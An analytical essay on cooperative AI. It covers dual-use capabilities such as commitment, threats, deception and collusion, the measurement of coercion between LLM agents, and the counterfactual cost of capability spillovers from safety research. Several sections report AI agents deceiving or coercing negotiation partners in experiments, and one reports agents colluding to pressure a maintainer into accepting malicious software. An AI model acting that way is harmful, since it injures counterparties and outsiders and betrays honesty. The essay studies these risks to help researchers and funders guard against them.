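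### Taking one cooperation score apart

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 shows how hard it is to reward cooperation specifically. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* that the organisers wanted skills "differentially useful for cooperation, relative to more general capabilities". Teams built populations of agents for four simulated worlds with 7 to 16 players each. The organisers tested them alongside unfamiliar agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. A team's agents were the majority ("residents") in some scenarios and the minority ("visitors") in others. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best existing baseline.

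The score was the average reward of the team's own agents. The strangers' rewards did not count, so the organisers relied on scenarios where an agent could do well for itself while also benefiting the group.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the results with measurement layouts, statistical models that infer separate abilities from performance on tasks with different demands. Each scenario carries labels for the demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. The analysis estimates an entry's ability θ_j for each of seven demands, along with a base chance ρ, which applies wherever a demand is absent. For demand j,

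λ_j = θ_j if the scenario makes the demand, and λ_j = ρ if it does not.

The expected score is the product of all seven values:

Λ = λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_7

Because the values multiply, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Two hypothetical entries show how a team can win without being better at cooperation. Entry A has a base chance of 0.98 and a reciprocity of 0.5, and entry B has 0.9 for both.

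| Scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperative demands | 0.98⁷ = 0.87 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.98⁶ × 0.5 = 0.44 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Entry B is better wherever reciprocity matters, but entry A wins the contest easily.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. High-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some low-scoring entries did better on estimated reciprocity and convention-following. The winning team had hard-coded its agents' behaviour for each world. The high-scoring entries may have gained much of their advantage from general competence, or from specialising in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

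The seven abilities are less distinct than their names suggest. The labels for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism applied to the same scenarios, so the data cannot separate them, and Tešić and colleagues kept only "time pressure". They also dropped every demand that was not associated with lower scores, and they interpret ability profiles only for entries whose scores the method predicted reasonably well. The base chance comes from the same games, so it is not an independent measure of general capability. Testing the same agents on tasks with no other players would show whether a high base chance reflects general competence.

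### Choosing which benchmark to build

Suppose a team can afford to build only one cooperation benchmark and runs the correlation test on several prototypes. A prototype that tests how well models predict what others will do would probably have a high correlation. Models might also soon reach the top of its scale, which is another thing funders consider. The prototype would still be useful alongside a test of whether models help their partners, because if a model understands what its partners need and still doesn't help, poor understanding probably isn't the reason.

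If the correlation is low, the team should next check whether the scores are stable by changing the co-players, the payoff scale and the wording, and seeing whether the models keep roughly the same order. If they don't, the benchmark may be measuring little beyond its own settings. The team should also look for parts that cancel out, such as competence and sharing in Yadav and colleagues' game. If the order holds and models from different developers differ, the benchmark probably measures something that training choices can change, which is the best reason to build it.

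A negative correlation suggests that the problem will get worse as models improve, which would make the benchmark urgent. But if the prompt tells models to maximise their own points, stronger models may score lower only because they follow the instruction better. Running the same games with an instruction to maximise the group's total would help distinguish these explanations. If stronger models still cooperate less, obedience to a selfish goal cannot explain the result.

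## Skills that serve cooperation and also coercion, deception and collusion

Research on cooperation can make an agent more dangerous to deal with in ways that no test of general capability would detect. Suppose a team teaches an agent to work out what the other side in a negotiation fears most. The agent can use this knowledge to keep the talks from breaking down, or to frighten the other side into conceding.

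Dafoe and colleagues see this overlap in all four of the things that cooperation draws on: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. An agent that understands others knows their weaknesses as well as their wishes. Communicating where interests conflict requires the ability to send messages that others accept as honest, which a liar also needs. Commitment supports threats as well as promises, and insights into institutions could help a narrow group manipulate those institutions. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, adds punishment, which upholds social norms but also makes extortion possible. It treats essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use.

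### One skill in two games

Commitment can do harm. In an invented example, a threatener can harm a target by 10 units while losing 1 unit itself, and it demands 4 units from the target to hold back.

Without commitment, the threat is not credible. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would only lower the threatener's payoff by 1. The target knows this and refuses, so both end up with a payoff of 0.

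Now suppose the threatener can bind itself in advance, perhaps by running on code that the target can inspect. A target that expects to lose 10 will prefer to pay 4. The payment moves 4 units from one to the other and leaves the total unchanged. But some targets will resist, because they misunderstand the threat, doubt it or have bound themselves never to pay. The threatener then loses 1 and the target loses 10, so total welfare falls by 11. If a target resists with probability q, the expected results are:

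- threatener: 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q
- target: −4(1 − q) − 10q = −4 − 6q
- total: −11q

The threatener gains on average as long as q is below 0.8. At q = 0.5, it gains 1.5 on average, while the two together lose 5.5. An agent that cares only about its owner's payoff would therefore make the threat even when it expects the joint loss to be much larger than its own gain.

The ability to commit can help both players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Without commitment, both defect, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other must choose between 3 and 1, so it cooperates and the total rises from 2 to 6.

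In both games, the agent visibly and irrevocably commits to making its later action depend on what the other player does. A player that refuses gets the same payoff of 1 it would have had anyway in the prisoner's dilemma, but under the threat it ends up 10 units worse off than if it had never met the threatener.

A target can also visibly bind itself never to pay, in which case nobody gains by threatening it. But if each side binds itself before learning what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat and the pair loses 11. The Foundation's course calls the rush to commit first a commitment race.

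*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) covers another defence, in which an agent treats a harmless extra aim as important so that threats fall on it instead of on what the agent's owner values. If this worked perfectly in the example, carrying out the threat would destroy 1 unit of real value instead of 11. Under one of the paper's prompts, an agent should also give in to severe and credible threats, but ignore bluffs, threats that do it no harm (such as a protester's vow to stop watering some houseplants) and threats that would harm it less than meeting the demand would. The target in the example gives in for the same reasons, since the threat is credible and the threatened loss of 10 is greater than the demand of 4.

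### The Foundation's definition of differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work that makes significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". Dual-use capabilities may not do so reliably, because they also have harmful uses.

The Foundation's definition of "cooperative capability" is stricter than the usual one. The ability to commit helps players out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it counts as dual-use because it can also be used in threats. The ability to understand others counts as dual-use too. If nearly every form of influence is dual-use, few skills qualify as cooperative. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing projects than for classifying skills as cooperative or dual-use.

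Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, both connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (10 March 2022) that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They said that to know whether it was succeeding, the Foundation would need a rigorous definition and a way to measure progress, and they presented what they called early-stage work on both.

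The measurement problem is still open. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course says there is no clear answer to what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI, and one of the Foundation's calls for proposals invites research on how far such progress is possible. The course says people in the field often consider the risks each time they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish, and it advises them to err on the side of caution and consult safety-minded colleagues. This advice is sensible, but like a questionnaire that authors fill in about their own work, it relies on researchers to judge their own projects.

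### What a measurement would need

To turn the definition into a measurement, researchers have to choose environments, co-players and a welfare function (a rule for combining everyone's payoffs into one score). They can then compare welfare with and without the skill for each combination of environment and co-players.

The two games above show how much depends on the first two choices. Commitment adds 4 to total welfare in the prisoner's dilemma and changes it by −11q in the threat game. If a share x of all encounters are threat games, the average effect is

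4(1 − x) − 11qx

The average turns negative once threat games make up about 78% of encounters if one target in ten resists, or about 42% if half do. The same skill can therefore pass or fail depending on which games the researchers include and how often the co-players resist.

The choice of welfare function matters most when every target gives in to threats. An agent that extorts 4 units from everyone it meets then leaves total welfare unchanged, so a measure based on the total would show no loss, while one based on the worse-off player's payoff would show a loss of 4.

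People who want a fair outcome can also disagree about which welfare function to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players both gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. Maximising the total payoff favours one option, and maximising the payoff of the worse-off player favours the other. Tossing a coin between them maximises the product of the two expected payoffs. But no impartial welfare function ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10. A team could therefore report its results under several functions. If a skill raises welfare under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter for that skill.

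The protocol behind the Concordia contest, in which teams built agents around the same language model, comes close to meeting the definition. Smith and colleagues aimed to measure an agent's cooperative intelligence across many environments and sets of co-players, but they deliberately included only environments where an agent must take up opportunities for mutual gain to do well. This is a reasonable way to measure cooperation, but it leaves out situations where threats and lies benefit an agent, so the results can't show how the contest's most persuasive agents would use that skill elsewhere.

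### Do coercive gains cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues give a reason to worry less about dual-use skills. They hypothesize that large, broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to improve overall welfare. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and they expect this benefit will often outweigh harm to people left out.

They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as the balance between two chess players hardly changes if both take lessons. But when two agents both become better at cooperating, each benefits from the other's improvement as well as its own. So even if research on cooperation cannot avoid improving coercion, the cooperative gains should add up while the coercive ones largely offset each other.

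They say this argument applies best to coercion that only transfers wealth. For coercion that destroys things, they rely on deterrence, noting that nuclear weapons made the leaders who possess them much more cautious. But deterrence has to keep working. If two agents in the threat game harmed each other once, each would lose 11, and it would take more than five successful prisoner's dilemmas to make up for the combined loss of 22.

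Inequality is a more serious problem for the argument. To extend the example, suppose both agents acquire the same skill at commitment, and each binds itself to retaliate if the other extorts anything from it. If each can harm the other by 10, an agent that demanded 4 would gain 4 but lose 10 to retaliation, so neither makes a demand. This is the cancellation that Dafoe and colleagues describe. But if the weaker agent can inflict only 2 units of harm, the stronger one still comes out 2 ahead, and any demand between 2 and 10 would be profitable. Neither agent could extort anything before they could commit, so an equal improvement in skill has allowed the stronger one to profit from its greater power.

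The hypothesis covers only broadly distributed gains, and Dafoe and colleagues leave open how its truth depends on the distribution of power. This could matter a great deal, because people will not all have equally good agents. In Anthropic's experiment with trading agents, people with weaker models got worse deals without noticing. That was ordinary bargaining and not coercion, but someone who doesn't notice a loss won't retaliate or look for a better agent. The cancellation argument is therefore more reassuring about a skill that every agent will soon have than about one that a single company can sell to its customers.

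Finally, Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones, since single cells combined into organisms, and tribes into cities and states. But they also say that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. If so, cooperation within groups grew alongside conflict between them.

Researchers also could not simply remove coercion from cooperative agents, since legal contracts work because each party accepts punishment if it breaks them. Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask whether some forms of a skill favour cooperation, and suggest that commitments made by several parties together may do so more than commitments made by one. The two games support this. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma would sign a contract to cooperate, since each gets 3 instead of 1, but no target would sign a contract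 that exposes it to a threat. Allowing only commitments signed by everyone they bind would keep the gain of 4 and rule out the loss of 11.

### Cooperation against outsiders

A contract that benefits the people who sign it can harm others. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Together they still gain 4, but their customers lose, say, 5. The sellers' choices and payoffs are the same as before, so the outcome would score as a success on a benchmark that counts only the players. With the customers included, total welfare falls by 1. This harm is a collusion externality, caused by better commitment without any threat or lie.

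Dafoe and colleagues mention bidders who rig auctions, criminals who rely on dark web reputation systems, and pricing software that might learn to keep prices high without firms explicitly communicating. AI agents have also begun to work together against outsiders. Anderson describes Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software.

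As a remedy, Hendrycks and his co-author propose favouring dispositions that are of little use to a closed group, such as a readiness to help strangers, which supports cooperation but does not help a cartel. They add that cooperation suits large groups that anyone can join and often benefits from openness and truth, while collusion takes place within a specific group and often depends on secrecy and lies. Work on honesty should therefore also discourage collusion.

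Some dispositions on their list pass this test better than others. An agent that cares about strangers would take the customers' loss into account. But they also recommend returning help, and reciprocity holds many cartels together, since each seller keeps its price high because the others do. Honesty can be just as selective, since conspirators who lie to everyone else need to trust one another. A disposition is safer if it applies to anyone affected by an agent's actions, not only to those who can return its help or punish it.

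Similarity is another possible basis for a closed group. According to the title of a preprint listed in Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models. Such signals could help copies of one model avoid wasteful conflict, but they could also lead the copies to favour each other over everyone else.

Hendrycks and his co-author describe the objection that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. The Foundation acknowledges in its course that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between the two, which partly supports the objection. In the sellers' game, the agents' behaviour towards each other would not show whether they were cooperating or colluding.

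The objection goes too far because cooperation and collusion differ in their payoffs for people outside the game. Researchers can include those people in a test and count their losses, but they still have to decide whose losses matter. Two small firms that cooperate to develop a better product also hurt their rivals, and few people would call that collusion. The overlap in skills is a good reason to reject cooperation research that ignores outsiders, but not a strong one to reject the whole field.

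### Attempts to measure the difference

The Cooperative AI Foundation granted Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project in 2025 and 2026 called *AI Coercive Capabilities: Concepts and Measurements*. The project aims to find practical ways to measure the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The grant summary notes that some of these capabilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. A low score could therefore also mean that a system is less able to cooperate.

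Hatz is also a co-author of Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, who separate three ways for one agent to steer another:

- persuasion changes the other agent's mind with information, arguments or framing;
- deception gives it false premises;
- coercion threatens it with costs and imposes them.

In one test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. When one agent was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. The researchers then told it to use one of the three methods.

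| Instruction | Obtained its preferred slot | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

As in the threat game, coercion often worked but also often left both sides with nothing. The 44.7% is an upper bound, because these negotiations could last only 8 turns instead of 12. The breakdowns happened mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6. With persuasion, they usually happened because this model offered a compromise and the other agent rejected it. A team that tested its agent against only one target could badly misjudge the risk.

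Dafoe and colleagues also suggested that cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that carry no penalty, might favour cooperation, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. But an agent can protect itself this way only if it notices the harm. Here, false statements worked better than threats and led to far fewer breakdowns. Deception also had the largest effect in separate tests where one agent had to approve another's request.

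Smith, Guo and colleagues measure only part of what the Foundation's definition requires. They told the agents to influence others, so the results show what models can do, not what they tend to do. The score in the scheduling test counts only the influencing agent's outcome. They also did not test whether the models that coerce or deceive best are also best at reaching agreements that benefit both sides.

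Tilli (2026), in *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, proposes the more general approach of studying particular properties of agents instead of simulating whole dilemmas. The blog version, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, explains that games such as the prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide to real behaviour because models have probably seen the games in training, react to irrelevant changes in wording, and may recognise that they are being tested. Models are also still weak at pursuing goals, so apparent cooperation may be incompetence. These criticisms apply to many of the game results used to judge cooperation benchmarks.

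Tilli lists 27 properties in five groups. Several concern dual-use skills directly:

| Property | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Can it communicate credibly, for example by removing its own options? |
| Coerciveness | Can it use threats of harm effectively? |
| Deception | Can it disguise its actions, reasoning or aims? |
| Impartiality | Does it cooperate better with some partners for irrelevant reasons? |
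| Exploitability | How easily can others take advantage of it? |

Impartiality could serve as a test for the closed groups that worry Hendrycks and his co-author. Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. Credibility, for example, is more worrying in an agent that also scores high on coerciveness. Researchers therefore need to study both how much of a property an agent has and how that property changes outcomes when agents interact. Without the second, they cannot tell from a list of scores whether a project has made differential progress. Tilli also acknowledges that researchers may have left out or badly defined an important property, and suggests using simulated dilemmas to check predictions based on the list.

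The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 joint funding call that lists collusion among the risks it covers, takes up this idea. The foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* describes one of the call's research areas and cites Tilli on the question of how the properties of individual agents affect the safety of a whole system.

A team with a specific project could start on a smaller scale. For example, if it trains agents to make commitments, it could test them before and after training in three games: one where commitment helps both players, one where it supports a threat, and one where two players can profit at a third party's expense. Reporting each player's payoffs separately would let readers apply their own welfare function. If the trained agents gained in the first game and left the other players no worse off in the other two, even against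 weaker opponents, that would be direct evidence of differential progress.

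## How much a capability spillover matters

A team that finds a capability spillover in its work still has to decide whether to continue. The harm from the spillover depends on the project's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. A training trick speeds up general progress very little if several other groups were about to publish it, but it may do so much more if nobody else would have found it for years and enough of the field adopts it.

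### A rough model of time brought forward

The following model is only an illustration and not a published method. Suppose a spillover makes the whole field progress faster by a fraction s, and others would have produced the same result L days later. During those L days, the field gets through as much work as it would otherwise have done in L(1 + s) days. After that, it moves at the speed it would have reached anyway but keeps its head start. The time brought forward is therefore

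T = s × L

A speed-up of 0.1% held for 180 days gives 0.001 × 180 = 0.18 days, or a little over four hours.

Both inputs are guesses, and the answer is only as good as they are. In days, it varies as follows:

| Speed-up | Lead of 30 days | Lead of 180 days | Lead of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

The largest figure is more than 2,000 times the smallest, and a reasonable person could defend either for some project.

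The lead is easier to estimate, because researchers can look for groups doing similar work. For example, two teams developed much the same technique for stabilising self-play at about the same time, which suggests a short lead. The speed-up is harder to estimate, because a gain of 10 points on reasoning benchmarks, like the one *SPIRAL* found in a small model, does not show how much faster the field will move. Researchers would have to guess how much of the field's work will use the method and how much faster that work will go. If 2% of the work went 5% faster, s would be 0.1%.

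The formula also assumes that the speed-up ends once others would have reached the same result. The speed-up may last longer if the result attracts investors and companies that stay in the field. It may grow if the result improves the tools of AI research, because each advance then helps produce the next.

### What a six-week delay is worth

A recent decision by Anthropic gives a sense of scale. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks from November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

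Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller number from the AI Futures Project's model, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible, because a six-week delay can take away much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

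The estimate is so small because it assumes that only the training run stops. Research and development continue, so the company loses just 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Like a spillover, a delay has to be compared with what would have happened without it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company loses even 5%, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers anyway.

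The forecasters' model also depends on strong assumptions about how AI will automate AI research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two: computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of progress, and AI's judgement about research ("research taste") improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin adapted the model so that one part of that judgement improved by only half a standard deviation, the date at which AI can outdo top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimate of 2 to 3 days may not be as sensitive to these assumptions, but it is not a measurement.

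At face value, it would take 11 to 17 projects with spillovers of 0.18 days each to cancel out Anthropic's delay. That makes a single project look minor, but under the same model some spillovers could matter more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, if this continued throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than twice that long.

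A short wait that recurs with every model therefore has a larger effect than a longer wait that happens once. By the same reasoning, a spillover that helps AI systems do AI research could bring progress forward by more than s × L, while a spillover that improves a single product probably would not.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-documented argument about a real spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training strengthens the behaviour they prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, and it later helped produce ChatGPT.

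One of them, Christiano (2023), defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He writes that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on its deeper problems, such as a model that learns to mislead its judges.

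He gives several reasons to expect a small spillover from safety research in general. Safety researchers are a small share of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and adding more people to a problem at once brings diminishing returns. He also thinks that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody became more certain to develop it. In a footnote, he "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The simple model gives a similar answer, since a 0.3% speedup over four years comes to 4.4 days.

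Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. He argued that others would not soon have done the same, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

The two came closer once they compared the $10 billion with total investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That makes it an increase of 2% to 5%. If progress rose in proportion to investment, such an increase would bring it forward by 7 to 18 days over one year. Christiano guessed less than a week for a one-year increase, noting that the answer depends on diminishing returns and on the importance of skilled people. Their estimates for the ChatGPT release as a whole were higher:

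| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner artificial general intelligence arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect | At least half |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he expected this money to go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does. He does not multiply his two answers, but their product is at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano's answers imply a small fraction of 1 to 4 weeks. They disagree much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, mainly because they differ on how well the next-best method would have worked.

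The evidence on that point is poor. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate its own most highly rated outputs and a later one trained with reinforcement learning. Some regular users saw little difference between the two, but the models may also have learned from different data. Habryka pointed to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had reportedly trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF lacked some of its faults.

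Habryka was also worried because ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race. He expected two such large companies to be less careful than the existing labs and to make regulation harder. An estimate in weeks leaves out these effects. The AI Futures Project's model also cannot capture the effect on investment, because it assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate.

### Can the harm be replaceable and the benefit not?

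Another objection is that the safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF, if others would have developed it anyway, or caused the harm, if others would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the good ones.

His answer is right about the logic. But anyone who discounts a project's harm because others would have done the work later must also discount its benefit, unless the project brought the benefit forward by more time than the harm. Christiano's account implies that this happened with RLHF. Safety researchers began working on it before it had much commercial value, which gave them extra years to study it, while companies would have adopted it anyway once it became profitable. The project would be justified if it brought the safety benefit forward by a long time and the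 capability gain by only a short time.

He then concedes a mistake that weakens this defence. He had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but he was wrong about the size by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not succeed until models were larger, which made an early start on RLHF less valuable. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

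### Avoiding spillovers, or accepting them

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend avoiding spillovers where possible. They argue that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected", while many important and tractable safety problems are neglected. A safety researcher who spends a year making models more capable adds only a little to what the many people in that field already do, and has a year less for neglected safety problems.

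This is a strong argument against doing capability research on purpose, because a safety researcher's time is poorly spent on work that changes little in a crowded field. It is a weaker argument against accidental spillover, which also changes little in a crowded field and is therefore less harmful.

Spillover would matter more if governments restricted capability research. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies would use 70% of their computing power to serve customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research, so spillover would account for half of all capability effort. A project whose spillover is harmless while everyone is racing could therefore become a significant source of capability progress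 during a slowdown.

The case for tolerating spillovers rests largely on the claim that some safety questions can only be studied with capable systems. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have models that are close to being dangerous and can show the failures in question. Similarly, Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Cooperation research offers some support, since most models in Piatti and colleagues' fishing simulation failed too early for researchers to learn much about how agents maintain an agreement.

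Researchers can need a capable model without needing to build one. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let the rest of the field build stronger systems is easier to follow now than in 2022, because anyone can study strong commercial models. The exceptions are questions about training, which require access to a model's weights, and questions about systems that companies have not released.

AI companies can make a more ambitious version of the argument, that a careful company should stay at the frontier to influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Hendrycks and Mazeika had already objected that no company can count on keeping a large lead, and that even if one could, spending more on safety might reduce risk further. Their objection applies less to an academic group that needs a capable model for one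 experiment, since the group is not trying to stay ahead.

Christiano adds that if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then invest more suddenly when they discover their mistake. He thinks this cancels most of the benefit of slowing progress. One reader replied that people could also decide not to rush once they found out. That is possible, but ChatGPT had just led people to rush. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) has a related worry that better algorithms accumulate while training is paused.

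### Agents on the same team

For research on cooperation, the lead depends heavily on who would pay for the same work. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more likely to be neglected when it does not fit companies' short-term incentives, and funders also consider neglectedness when they screen proposals. Companies have a strong short-term incentive to improve coordination within a team, because a company that sells agents for programming or research earns more if ten of them can divide a task without duplicating work. OpenAI already trains models to act as subordinates in a team.

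An academic group that invents a better way to divide tasks may therefore be only a month ahead of a company. If the method speeds up general progress by 0.1%, a 30-day lead brings that progress forward by 0.03 days, and a 180-day lead by 0.18 days. But the benefit of safer or more reliable teams also arrives only a month early. If both leads shrink by the same factor, the balance between safety and capability stays the same and the project matters less, so a low counterfactual spillover is not a reason to do it.

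The speed-up for teamwork may also be larger than for most cooperation research, because companies use agents to do AI research. A method that helps agents work together could speed up the development of the next generation of agents. A team that studies coordination should test whether its method helps with machine-learning experiments, and assume a larger s if it does.

Companies have less reason to pay for research on some of the safety questions about teams of agents, such as how to stop agents deferring to a colleague who proposes something harmful. They will want to prevent embarrassing failures, but a quick fix for one product may satisfy them. A project on that question could therefore bring capability gains only slightly sooner than they would otherwise arrive, and the safety benefit much sooner. Christiano's defence of RLHF depended on the same combination.

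### Agents with conflicting principals

The incentives are different when agents act for different people or organisations (their principals). Customers will pay for an agent that gets them a better price. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers came from a company's research group, so academic work on claiming a larger share of a deal is probably only slightly ahead of industry, and others could easily supply both its spillover and its benefit.

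A customer has much less reason to pay for an agent that leaves the other side better off. Companies will do some work on such agents, because an agent that ruins good deals is a bad product, and a company that runs a marketplace and charges both sides wants both to return. But the gain from a fair procedure, or from a commitment that binds everyone who signs it, is spread over many parties, and no single developer captures most of it. Research on these procedures and commitments is therefore more likely to produce benefits that would otherwise come much later or not at all.

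If no company was about to build a reliable way for agents to bind themselves, the researchers who build one are more responsible for both the promises and the threats it makes possible. The time model does not measure the harm from these threats, because a credible threat damages its target no matter how fast the field is moving. A team working on agents with conflicting principals should therefore give more weight to the tests for coercion and collusion, and usually less to a small gain in general reasoning.

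Companies' interests could change this assessment. Google DeepMind already helps fund multi-agent safety research, so industry pays some attention to the subject. A team can check this for its own project by asking developers what they plan to build in the next year, though a company with a secret project may not answer.

### The costs of too much caution

Avoiding every spillover also has drawbacks for researchers. Christiano describes an alignment community that refuses to work on any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. Its members would have little practice at making ideas work by the time they had something important to build. He compares the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

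Delay can also make safety harder to achieve. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimates that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. If that holds for the protocols agents will use to trade and negotiate, research completed after companies have chosen those protocols will have much less influence.

The simple model helps a team decide whether to withhold a result. Suppose the team keeps a method secret for L days and nobody else finds it in that time. The team prevents s × L days of general acceleration, but safety researchers go without the method for all L days. L cancels out, so with a speed-up s of 0.1%, secrecy is worthwhile only if a day of general acceleration does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a day without the method. That could be true, since general progress affects everyone and many safety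 methods have few users, but it is a demanding condition for a method that would protect people from agents already in use.

Publication can even discourage capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to separate safety work from capability work, because most research is probably a mix of both. It proposes that companies publish nearly everything they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used this computing power for capabilities would then pay for the research alone and share the results with its competitors. But if the rule required too much disclosure, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to real products.

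Researchers can avoid much of the harm of secrecy, because a paper's safety result is often separate from its most reusable technique. A team that trains agents to keep promises could publish how well the agents did and how to test them, but leave out a general trick that made training cheaper. Outsiders could still check the result if the team released the trained agents. If they need the trick to repeat the experiment, the team could share it privately with a few groups, although each added group makes a leak more likely.

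## How funders screen cooperative AI proposals

Funders can act on a likely spillover before the research begins by declining to fund the project or asking the team to change its plan. The Cooperative AI Foundation has published detailed rules for two calls for proposals, one it ran alone in 2025 and one it announced with several partners in June 2026.

### Two pages first, then a full proposal

The 2025 process followed a disappointing 2024, when the Cooperative AI Foundation funded three proposals worth about £660,000 in total, less than half of its grant budget. The Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) reports that a large majority of applications were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match its priorities. The post mentions no proposal that was rejected because of its risks.

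Under the new rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), applicants first sent a pre-proposal of up to two pages with an estimated budget and project length. Reviewers then invited a small number of them to write a full proposal. Those applicants received detailed feedback and could revise their plans before the final decision. The Foundation expected to cut its effort on the early stages by about 40%, and accepted that it would sometimes reject a good idea too soon.

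The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* list five things that reviewers consider:

- impact, meaning how much the results would matter to society if the project succeeded;
- tractability, or whether this team is likely to succeed;
- neglectedness, or how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant;
- risk, which covers harmful consequences "such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and whether the team manages them appropriately;
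- cost-effectiveness.

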